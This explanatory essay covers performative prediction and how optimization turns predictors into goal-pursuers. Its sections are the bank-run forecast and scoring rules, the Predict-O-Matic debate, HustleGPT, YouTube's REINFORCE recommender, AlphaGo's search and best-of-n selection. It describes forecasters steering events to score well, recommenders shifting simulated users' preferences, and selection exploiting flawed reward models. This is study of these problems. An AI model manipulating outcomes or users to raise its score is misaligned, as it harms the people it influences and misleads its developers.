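Developers usually train and judge forecasters with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. Squared error is an example. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term penalizes misreporting and is zero when p = q. The second measures how uncertain the event is, which an ordinary forecaster cannot change. John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956, writing that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event (quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025).

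The newspaper's model can influence it. Substituting q = 0.1 + 0.8p gives an expected error of

0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)².

| Announced probability | True probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.2125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast gets the worst score. A forecaster that announces 1 loses a little for exaggerating, because the true probability is only 0.9, but gains much more by making the event less uncertain. Announcing 0 scores equally well. A forecaster that took its influence into account would therefore have an incentive to make the bank's fate easy to predict, whether or not the bank survived.

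Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering moves the world to a state that the model can predict better. Suppose the paper has been announcing 0.5 and switches to 1. If depositors behaved as before, its expected error would double from 0.25 to 0.5. But the announcement changes their behaviour and the error falls to 0.1, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

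Changing the scoring rule does not fully solve this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single honest fixed point in which some other forecast has a better expected score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest unless it gives some outcome probability zero. For events with two outcomes, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules are barely usable because they may require stakes of millions of dollars for a forecast near two thirds but only a few cents for one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

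The proofs concern a forecaster that knows how people will react and chooses the announcement with the best expected score. Retraining instead fits the model to the latest data, treating them as fixed, and never compares the results that different announcements would bring about. In the bank example, retraining drifts to 0.5, where the expected error is highest, while an optimizer steers away from it to 0 or 1. So if a deployed model's forecasts and the world have converged, that isn't evidence that the model was steering toward that result.

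Developers can select a model for its influence on events without intending to. Suppose they release two versions of the bank model, one whose public forecast is 0.5 and one whose public forecast is 1, and keep whichever has the smaller error after a year. They will keep the second, whose error is smaller because its forecast influences the outcome. The training method matters too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning systems would improve their scores by changing the data they later received. Systems trained by meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how the model learns, sometimes did, as did systems using Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. In a simulated recommendation service, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the users.

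Oesterheld and colleagues recommend training methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, as ordinary retraining does. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring several forecasters against one another in a zero-sum contest, so that no forecaster gains an advantage by making an event easier for all of them to predict. Another remedy is to ask the forecaster what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast.

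### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski published a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a start-up building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern questions the founder's view of the machine as impartial, objecting that its predictions will influence events once everybody uses it. If it forecasts that stocks will rise, people will buy stocks and prices will rise. Several different forecasts could each come true this way, so something must determine which one the machine gives.

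In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) offered money for a good reason to think that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He thought it wouldn't, because even if its model of the world included a box in an office that gives accurate forecasts, nothing would mark that box as the machine itself. He also thought the machine couldn't take its own answer into account while working it out.

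In the comments on Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. He argued that a model that stored its method of predicting in one place and a description of that method in another would be needlessly complicated, so training would tend to merge the two. Maxwell answered that a predictor doesn't automatically contain knowledge of how it works, just as having a brain doesn't teach anyone neuroscience. Both arguments are speculative, since neither had experimental support.

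Lukas Finnveden objected that if developers score a model's forecasts on events that those forecasts have influenced, training will favour any model that happens to find answers which come true, whatever it knows about itself. He agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. The dispute therefore seems to depend mainly on how developers train the model, and less on whether it has a concept of itself.

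Maxwell later described several routes to self-fulfilling prophecies that need no self-knowledge, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. A machine might believe only that some predictor exists whose forecasts always come true. If it predicts the future by revising a story until it is consistent, it will keep changing that predictor's forecast and the public's reaction until they match, which is a fixed point. Repeated questions can have the same effect. If the operators ask again each time the machine has received news of its last answer, its answers will keep changing until news of one no longer changes the next.

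These routes explain how a machine could find a fixed point, but not why it would favour one that suits it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a test for such a preference. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling the model that they will ignore its answer, which applies the causal test for agency to a forecast. If the model predicts simpler experiments only when told that researchers will act on its answer, it may be choosing predictions that are easy to fulfil.

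In Demski's own example in the comments, someone keeps asking a predictor what he himself is going to do, and often does it if he understands how. This makes him more predictable, the machine learns the new pattern, and he becomes more predictable still, all without any steering by the machine. Demski argued that the person and the machine together carry out an optimization that neither performs alone.

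A small experiment supports the claim that people adapt to forecasts about them. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI system predicted their choice. The system followed a fixed policy and never updated its predictions. People's choices changed in different ways under different policies, and the system's accuracy rose because they had adapted to it. Someone who saw only the accuracy might have concluded that the system was getting better at predicting people.

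### The operator who carries out the answers

In March 2023 a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall promised to do everything a question-answering system told him to do, and to keep it informed of the cash balance. The system was GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces his prompt, which cast the model as "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and only one goal, to turn that into as much money as possible, quickly and legally.

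GPT-4 proposed a website that would earn commissions on environmentally friendly products. Fall paid $8.16 for the domain and $29 for hosting, and GPT-4 then instructed him to spend $40 on advertising, among other things. According to The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT*, he reported $130 in revenue after a week and claimed to have raised about $7,800 from investors. On 12 April he gave his other work priority over the project, leaving a site with one blog post and placeholder text. The project is poor evidence of GPT-4's business ability, because Fall's Twitter following had grown from under 4,000 to more than 96,000 and the publicity probably attracted the investors.

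The arrangement is more informative than how much money it took in. OpenAI had built a model that answers with text. Fall wrote the goal and completed a feedback loop by carrying out the model's answers and typing in the results. Whether or not GPT-4 had any aim of its own, it and Fall together could respond to how the business was doing, since a report that the advertisements had failed could lead to a different instruction. The model's only access to the money was through Fall's messages, so if he had typed in a false balance, its next instruction would have been a response to that balance.

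The ultimate goal was therefore Fall's, but many of the intermediate ones came from GPT-4. It also suggested hiring a writer and developing subscription software, neither of which he had asked for. An operator who accepts such suggestions takes on goals he didn't choose, because they appear to serve his original one. Fall could end the project by losing interest, with no change to the model.

Fall told the blog of Mercury, a financial company, that he had wanted to follow the instructions "to a T". A person who does this still takes part in every step but no longer judges any of them. He can stop an instruction he finds illegal or absurd, but only if he checks for such problems as he reads. Otherwise the system pursues whatever the prompt specifies, and anything he cares about but forgot to include doesn't affect the result.

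When doctors stop checking a model's forecasts, the hospital loses a way to discover the model's mistakes. A doctor who knows that fast-growing tumours respond to radiation might treat a patient despite a poor forecast, and the patient's survival would then be evidence against withholding treatment because of such forecasts. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers could look for cases in which doctors gave treatment despite a bad prognosis or never saw the AI's prediction, and give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. If every doctor follows the threshold, the records will contain no such cases, and the hospital will have to run an experiment to get the evidence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers'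 patients.

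## YouTube's recommender: from predicting clicks to pursuing watch time

YouTube has to choose a handful of videos for each viewer from a catalogue of many millions. Several candidate generators nominate videos, and a ranking model then puts them in order. In 2016 three Google engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, described a candidate generator that was trained on viewing histories only to predict the next video a person would watch. Their ranking model estimated how long the person would watch each nominated video. Watch time therefore already mattered to YouTube, but the model forecast it for one video at a time.

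The predictor influenced its later training data, because people find many of the videos they watch through recommendations. But training scored each prediction without regard to what the viewer did after the next video.

### From the next video to the whole session

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a candidate generator that does get such credit. The team, which again included Covington, set up recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem:

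- The state s summarizes the viewer's history. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary and revises it after each event, computes the state from earlier videos and from context such as the device and the time.
- The action a is one video to nominate.
- The reward r reflects what the viewer does with that video. A recommendation that nobody clicks earns zero.
- The policy π(a | s) gives every video a probability in that state.

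The engineers wanted the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward,

J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + …],

where E is the average over the sequences of states and videos that the policy would produce. In practice they added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. To improve the policy they used a standard algorithm called REINFORCE, which adjusts the network in the direction

∇J(π) = E[Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

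The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the adjustment that makes video aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Rₜ is the total reward from step t onward, with later rewards counting for less. If 5 units of reward followed one recommendation and 50 followed another, the second recommendation's adjustment is weighted ten times as heavily. If every Rₜ were 1, this would be ordinary training to predict which video comes next in the log. Mathematically, moving from predictor to policy only changes how much each example counts.

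The formula assumes that the current policy chose the videos in the log, but older versions and other candidate generators had chosen most of them. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each example by π(a | s)/β(a | s), where β is the probability that the earlier systems would have picked that video. If the new policy would choose a video three times as often as the old ones did, each logged example of that choice counts three times. They estimated β by adding a second output to the same network and training that output only to predict the earlier systems' choices.

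A simulation in the paper shows why the ratio matters. Ten videos are worth 1 to 10 points each. The old system picks the worst video 10 times in 55 and the best once in 55, for an average of 4 points. Without the ratio, a new learner chooses each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old system picked it. It favours mid-value videos, picks the best one less than 5 per cent of the time and averages 5.5 points. With the ratio, it learns to pick the best video every time.

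The version in use is an approximation. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all later recommendations, and a few enormous products would then outweigh all the others. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current video and capped it at e³, or about 20. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, this approximation doesn't correct for how often the new policy would bring viewers into a given state.

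The last change, which gives the paper its title, accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. Plain REINFORCE tends to put nearly all its probability on a single video. The engineers added a multiplier, K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of draws from the policy. With K = 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1 per cent and less than 0.1 for a video with a probability of 30 per cent. As a result, training concentrates on the other videos when one is already almost certain to appear on the page.

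### What the live experiments compared

Chen and colleagues tested these changes one after another on YouTube's users.

| Change | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add data from partly random recommendations | Same amount of data without them | Watch time +0.07% |
| Weight examples by π/β | Weighting by reward alone | Videos viewed +0.53%; no significant change in watch time |
| Add the multiplier, K = 16 | The π/β model | Watch time +0.85%; videos viewed −0.16% |
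| Remove the multiplier, K = 1 | K = 16 | Watch time −0.66% |
| Raise the cap from e³ to e⁵ | Cap of e³ | Watch time −0.52% |

Each successful change became part of the control for the next test, and the updated system also produced the data for the next round of training, so the effects can't be added into a total gain. The fourth test roughly reversed the third and gave a loss of similar size, which is fairly convincing evidence that the multiplier helped.

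However, every model in the table, including the controls, was a reinforcement learner. The experiments therefore show which kind of reinforcement learning worked best, but not how much YouTube gained by replacing its old next-watch predictor. There is less public evidence about that gain. In June 2019 Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, had told a conference that the new system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1 per cent. A YouTube spokesman disputed the claim about its success and said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by reducing a bias toward popular videos.

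The spokesman's account fits the finding that weighting by π/β nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that Chen and colleagues never tested whether counting later rewards produced the gains. They didn't vary the discount on future reward, and in their simulations a recommendation has no effect on the viewer. The measured gains may come entirely from a better spread of videos.

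### Later versions, at YouTube and elsewhere

The ranking stage offers a cleaner comparison. YouTube used to combine its predictions about each video, such as the chance of a click and the likely watch time, using a hand-designed formula with automatically tuned settings. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a small network that uses reinforcement learning to find the order that leads to the most long-term satisfaction. The network beat the old formula by 0.21 per cent on YouTube's satisfaction measure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.38. A version with a better model of how people scan a list scored 0.66 per cent higher than the first network.

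Their network ranks videos partly by how much more reward it predicts after a click than after the viewer leaves the page. Leaving has a value too, because people who leave often come back through the home page or a search. When the engineers set that value to zero, satisfaction from the page they were ranking rose by 0.2 per cent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46 per cent. Unlike the 2019 experiments, this test provides direct evidence that counting what viewers do later improves the result.

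The goal is also easy to locate in this design. The models that predict clicks and watch time are still predictors, and the ranking network, which has only about 10,000 parameters, takes their estimates as inputs. The network's goal comes from the reward that engineers chose, and they could remove it by returning to the old formula without changing the predictors. The formula served a goal too, but the engineers pursued that goal themselves by tuning the formula. Neither this network nor the 2019 policy needs to predict what a viewer will do for the rest of the evening when it picks a video, because training already accounted for the effects of recommendations on later viewing. If long videos began driving people away, retraining would change the recommendations, so by the causal test the agent here is the training process.

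Some of YouTube's later work returns to prediction. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025), in *PLUM*, adapted Google's Gemini language model to generate the identifier of the next video that a viewer will click. A hand-designed reward determines how often each past click appears in the training data, but the model is still trained to predict the next choice. The researchers compared the new model with a production model that engineers had been refining since the work of Chen and colleagues, letting each nominate the same number of extra videos. The new model produced 0.80 per cent more views of long videos and 0.39 per cent more of short ones. Since the two models also differ in size and architecture, this doesn't show which training goal is better.

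Other companies have adopted various rewards for whole sessions, although *RecoMind* (2025) calls the switch from supervised to reinforcement learning costly and risky for an existing system. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, avoided the switch at the image-sharing site Pinterest. They credit a recommendation with the saves and downloads that come later in the session, and these credits can serve as training labels for an ordinary supervised model. A model trained this way still makes predictions, but it predicts how much activity a recommendation will lead to. When the ranking favours recommendations with high predictions, the system as a whole pursues long sessions.

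*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company VK, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the 2019 paper, between a reinforcement learner and two predictors given the same architecture, music data and computing time. The learner's estimated reward per session was 0.631, against 0.605 for a model that predicts the next track and 0.618 for one that predicts the next track a listener will like or finish. The tests were all offline, and the estimates rely partly on a model of how listeners react.

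They also added a search to the finished models. The program generates several possible continuations of a session, predicts the listener's reactions, and plays the first track of the best continuation. With this search, the second predictor matched the reinforcement learner on predicted reward. They used the same listener model to choose the continuations and to score the results, so real listeners might not notice any improvement. Still, a few lines of search code can give a predictor the session-long goal that the reinforcement learner acquired in training.

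### Why a session reward favours changing the viewer

Suppose a recommender can make two suggestions to a woman who likes pottery videos. She would watch any pottery video for 10 minutes. She would watch only 6 minutes of the first episode of a drama, but after that she would watch 20 minutes of the second.

| First suggestion | Second suggestion | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pottery, 10 minutes | Pottery, 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
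| Drama, 6 minutes | Drama, 20 minutes | 26 minutes |

A system that maximizes the next watch suggests pottery, while one that maximizes the session suggests the drama, because the first episode changes what she wants. In the notation above, the action aₜ affects the next state sₜ₊₁, and J includes the reward collected there. The system can therefore increase J either by matching her present taste better or by changing it.

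A viewer who spends an evening watching a series may be delighted to have found it or may regret the evening, but her watch time is the same either way. YouTube's later satisfaction measures help distinguish these cases to some extent, but a viewer whose tastes have changed will report satisfaction according to her new tastes.

The algorithm sums rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it gets no direct reward for changing someone's interests over months. The approximate correction further weakens the incentive to do so, because the algorithm doesn't fully account for which states a new policy would create. However, engineers also compare versions over days or weeks and keep those with better metrics, which adds a slower round of selection on top of the training.

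### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger and colleagues studied what such an outer round of selection does. In one test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero, so its most accurate prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict on the next step. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this. Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often began predicting more than 0.5.

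The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next step. The researchers set the learners to value only the present step's reward, so they should never cooperate. In three of five runs, Q-learning cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, it tended to also receive the point from having cooperated the step before. Setting a system to value only immediate reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act that way.

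Their simulated news service applies the same selection to 20 recommenders, each of which tries to predict what a user will click. The simulation assumes that showing an article makes the user more interested in its topic, and that users who dislike what they see visit less often. Across 20 trials, the recommenders became accurate faster with selection than without it, and they changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than the others when they were right more than about 60 per cent of the time, and less change below that level. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news service.

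Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement learning itself in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each of their simulated users has a taste, represented as a direction on a circle, and tends to drift toward tastes that the available content will satisfy. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users with tastes around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a recommender that maximizes immediate engagement with one that maximizes engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the chosen items by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

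| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender is the best of the three by the usual measure, but its choices are worthless by the standards its users held before it changed them. The short-sighted recommender changed users in the same direction, though less, so a short horizon doesn't fully solve the problem. A possible remedy, shown in the last row, is to train the recommender to do well by all three standards at once. This reduced engagement by about 30 per cent.

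These results show that learning algorithms can find and act on the incentive. They provide little evidence of how strongly it operates on YouTube, because both teams simulated users whose tastes were easy to change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

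### Audits of real recommendations

Most attempts to measure YouTube's influence have looked for political "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead a viewer step by step to more extreme videos. In 2019 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels, along with more than 72 million comments. They found that many people who commented on milder channels later moved to more extreme ones. Comments can't show whether recommendations caused the move or the viewers would have moved anyway.

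Automated accounts avoid that problem because they have no interests of their own. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 of them in an audit published in 2023. YouTube recommended videos that matched the politics of an account's history, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as conspiracy channels, grew but never exceeded 2.5 per cent, though more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one video from them.

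An automated account that clicks whatever comes next may behave very differently from a person. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues instead recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentments. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else.

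Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024. Their bots first copied the viewing histories of real people. Some bots then kept copying the person, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. This is the best evidence against a strong push toward extremes, though it describes YouTube after the company changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce extreme content.

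In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change what people believe. In four experiments, they showed nearly 9,000 participants real YouTube videos on their own site, where they made the recommendations either balanced or slanted. The effects on political opinions were small and inconsistent. But the exposure was short, so the experiments could easily have missed an influence that accumulates over a year.

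The audits are strong evidence against the claim that YouTube routinely radicalizes ordinary viewers. They are a weaker test of the incentive in the session reward, which favours whatever keeps people watching, whether or not it is politically extreme. The audits would not detect a recommender that led people to prefer long series or to open the site whenever they were bored. None of them compared a recommender trained on session reward with one trained only to predict the next video.

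An objective that adds up reward over a session gives a recommender an incentive to change its viewers, and simulated recommenders do act on that incentive. Nobody has yet publicly shown a large shift in real viewers that looks like the result of a recommender pursuing that objective. YouTube could test for one by giving similar groups of viewers recommenders with different reward horizons, then some months later giving every group the same recommendations and comparing what they choose to watch.

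## AlphaGo: a move predictor joined to a search

VK's music recommender gained a session-long goal when engineers added a few lines of search code to a model that only predicts. Google DeepMind had built the best-known system of this kind, AlphaGo, a decade earlier. AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. One of its main parts was a neural network trained only to predict a strong human player's next move.

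In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150, so no computer can check every continuation.

### The move predictor

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training the predictor, which they call a policy network, on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games that strong players had played on the KGS Go Server. The network gives every legal move in a position a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the person had played, whoever won the game. On positions outside the training data, the network's most probable move matched the human move 57.0 per cent of the time, against 44.4 per cent for the best earlier predictor.

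The network plays fairly well by itself because it copies people who were trying to win. It got a higher rating than Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. But by the causal test it is not an agent, because it would go on suggesting the same moves even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

### How the search works

AlphaGo combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. For each move a in a position s, the program stores the policy network's probability P, the number of times N that it has explored the move, and the average result Q of those explorations, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. It then repeats four steps:

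1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + u(s, a), then does the same in the next position, until it reaches the edge of the part it has explored. On the opponent's turns, it judges results from the opponent's side. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N).
2. **Expansion.** Once the search has come to a new position often enough, the program adds it to the tree, and the policy network supplies probabilities for the moves available there.
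3. **Evaluation.** A second network, the value network, predicts who will win from the new position. A much faster and cruder move predictor also plays the game out to the end, and the rules determine the winner. AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. **Backup.** The program adds one to N for every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new result.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

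Suppose the bonus is P / (1 + N). The policy network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The program has explored A nine times, with an average result of 0.40, and B once, with a result of 0.50. Adding the bonus to the average gives A a total of 0.40 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 and B a total of 0.50 + 0.1/2 = 0.55, so the program explores B next, although a human player would be six times as likely to choose A. The prediction determines where the search begins, but its influence on a move's total shrinks each time the program explores that move.

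The aim of winning comes from those results. If an engineer changed one sign in the backup step, so that the program recorded wins as losses and losses as wins, the same search with the same two networks would favor moves that lead to losing. It might take longer to find those moves, because the policy network would still assign high probabilities to good ones.

### Separating search from self-play

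AlphaGo also learned from games against itself, so not all of its strength comes from search. Silver and colleagues rated different combinations of its parts on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games. The last two rows give the ratings of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without human games.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1,517 |
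| Search with playouts and only a simple move predictor | 1,457 |
| Search with playouts and the policy network | 2,416 |
| The same, plus the value network | 2,890 |
| The same, on many machines | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The clearest measure of what search adds is the 899-point difference between the policy network alone and the same network with search and playouts. Both versions learned only from human games, and Silver and colleagues found that the version with search won 96 per cent of the games between them. The second row shows that search also needs a good predictor, since search with only a simple one did slightly worse than the policy network alone.

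Self-play contributed less in this first version. The researchers trained a copy of the policy network further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for winning against earlier copies of itself. When neither network used search, the new one won more than 80 per cent of games against the original, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 points. They then used its games to train the value network, which added 474 points to the program with search. But the original policy network guided the search better than the stronger one. The researchers suggest this is because people choose among a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. The finished AlphaGo therefore took its suggested moves from a network trained only to predict human play.

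In AlphaGo Zero, the contributions of the network and the search are harder to separate. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a random network and had the program play itself, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. They trained the network to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better moves for the network to predict. Adding search to the finished network raised its rating by 2,130 points. But the network alone, rated 3,055, already played almost as well as the complete AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, partly because it had been trained to imitate the results of search and partly because its design was better.

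For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human moves. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

### Keeping the best of many outputs

Most tasks have no exact rules for simulating what happens next, but a simpler search works with any model that can produce varied outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n outputs, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. A shop could have a language model write 1,000 subject lines for an email, use a second model to estimate how many customers would open the email with each one, and send the version with the highest estimate. The shop's system then chooses subject lines for their expected effect on customers, even though the first model only writes plausible ones.

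The usual measure of how strongly this selects is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely selection makes the chosen output. To calculate it, give every output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. An ordinary output is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has the probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n among them, the result is

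log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats, so selection makes a typical winner about 370 times as likely as it was before. Multiplying n by ten adds only about 2.3 nats, so the selection pressure rises slowly while the computation required rises in proportion to n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this widely used formula gives an upper limit, which is not always the exact value. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, selection can at most make one answer certain, a change of 0.69 nats however many samples the program draws. The formula is close to the true value when the model rarely produces the same output twice, as with long texts.

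### How selection exploits a flawed score

A score is usually only an estimate of what people want. Suppose it equals an output's true quality plus a random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of the winner's lead over the average score then comes from error. The winner is therefore typically worse than its score suggests, but its expected true quality still rises with n.

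Strong selection does more damage when the scorer rates a few outputs much too highly. If one output in 500 gets a top score because of an error in the scorer, a sample of 10 has a 2 per cent chance of including such an output, but a sample of 1,000 has an 86 per cent chance. For example, a scorer may have learned that longer answers tend to be better, because this was true in its training data. A large enough sample will contain an answer that is longer than any in the training data but no better, and the scorer will rank it first.

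Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large model played the part of the human judges. Smaller models learned to imitate its judgments and then selected the best of n answers, which the large model scored. Its score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the change in true score followed

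R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the scorer. The true score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, which means four times the divergence, selection has lost everything it gained. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted their results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Scorers trained on more data can withstand more selection, but the benefit grows very slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score they reached grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40 per cent over the range tested. (A formula using log M itself fitted almost as well.) Here too a model stood in for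 human judges, so neither experiment covers cases in which people approve of an answer that doesn't serve them.

### Asking a predictor for success

A predictor can also pursue a goal without generating and comparing alternatives. In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which predicts actions the way a language model predicts words. They trained it on recordings of games and simulated robots. Each step of a recording listed the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken. To use the model, a person enters a high target for future reward, and the model predicts which action would come next in a recording with that reward. The program carries out that action, lowers the target by any reward received, and repeats.

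If R is the requested reward, an accurate model gives an action the probability

P(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) × P(R | s, a).

As in AlphaGo, one factor is the ordinary prediction and the other favours success. However, requesting a high reward doesn't always select the action with the highest average reward. Suppose the recordings contain a safe option that always yields 10 and a gamble that yields 100 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing. If the user requests 100, the model will predict the gamble, because every recording with a reward of 100 contains it, although its average reward is only 1. Gao and colleagues listed Decision Transformers among the methods that had yet to be tested for a tendency to exploit flawed scores.

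Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues presented in 2025, uses search again, this time with real objects. The researchers first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict an abstract summary of the missing parts of a scene, rather than their individual pixels. They then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that predicts how a robot arm's movements change the scene. Neither stage involved a reward or a task.

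A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program tries out many possible movements in the model, chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, carries it out, and looks again through the camera. The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. It reached the target position every time, and it grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. Given photographs of the intermediate stages as well, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and a box in 65 per cent. The goal comes from the photograph and the line of code that measures the distance to it, since the model only predicts what will happen.

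### Searching over programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies selection repeatedly to computer programs. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, a separate evaluator runs and scores each one, and the high scorers become the starting point for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. The evolved programs were usually search methods themselves, given a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object they could.

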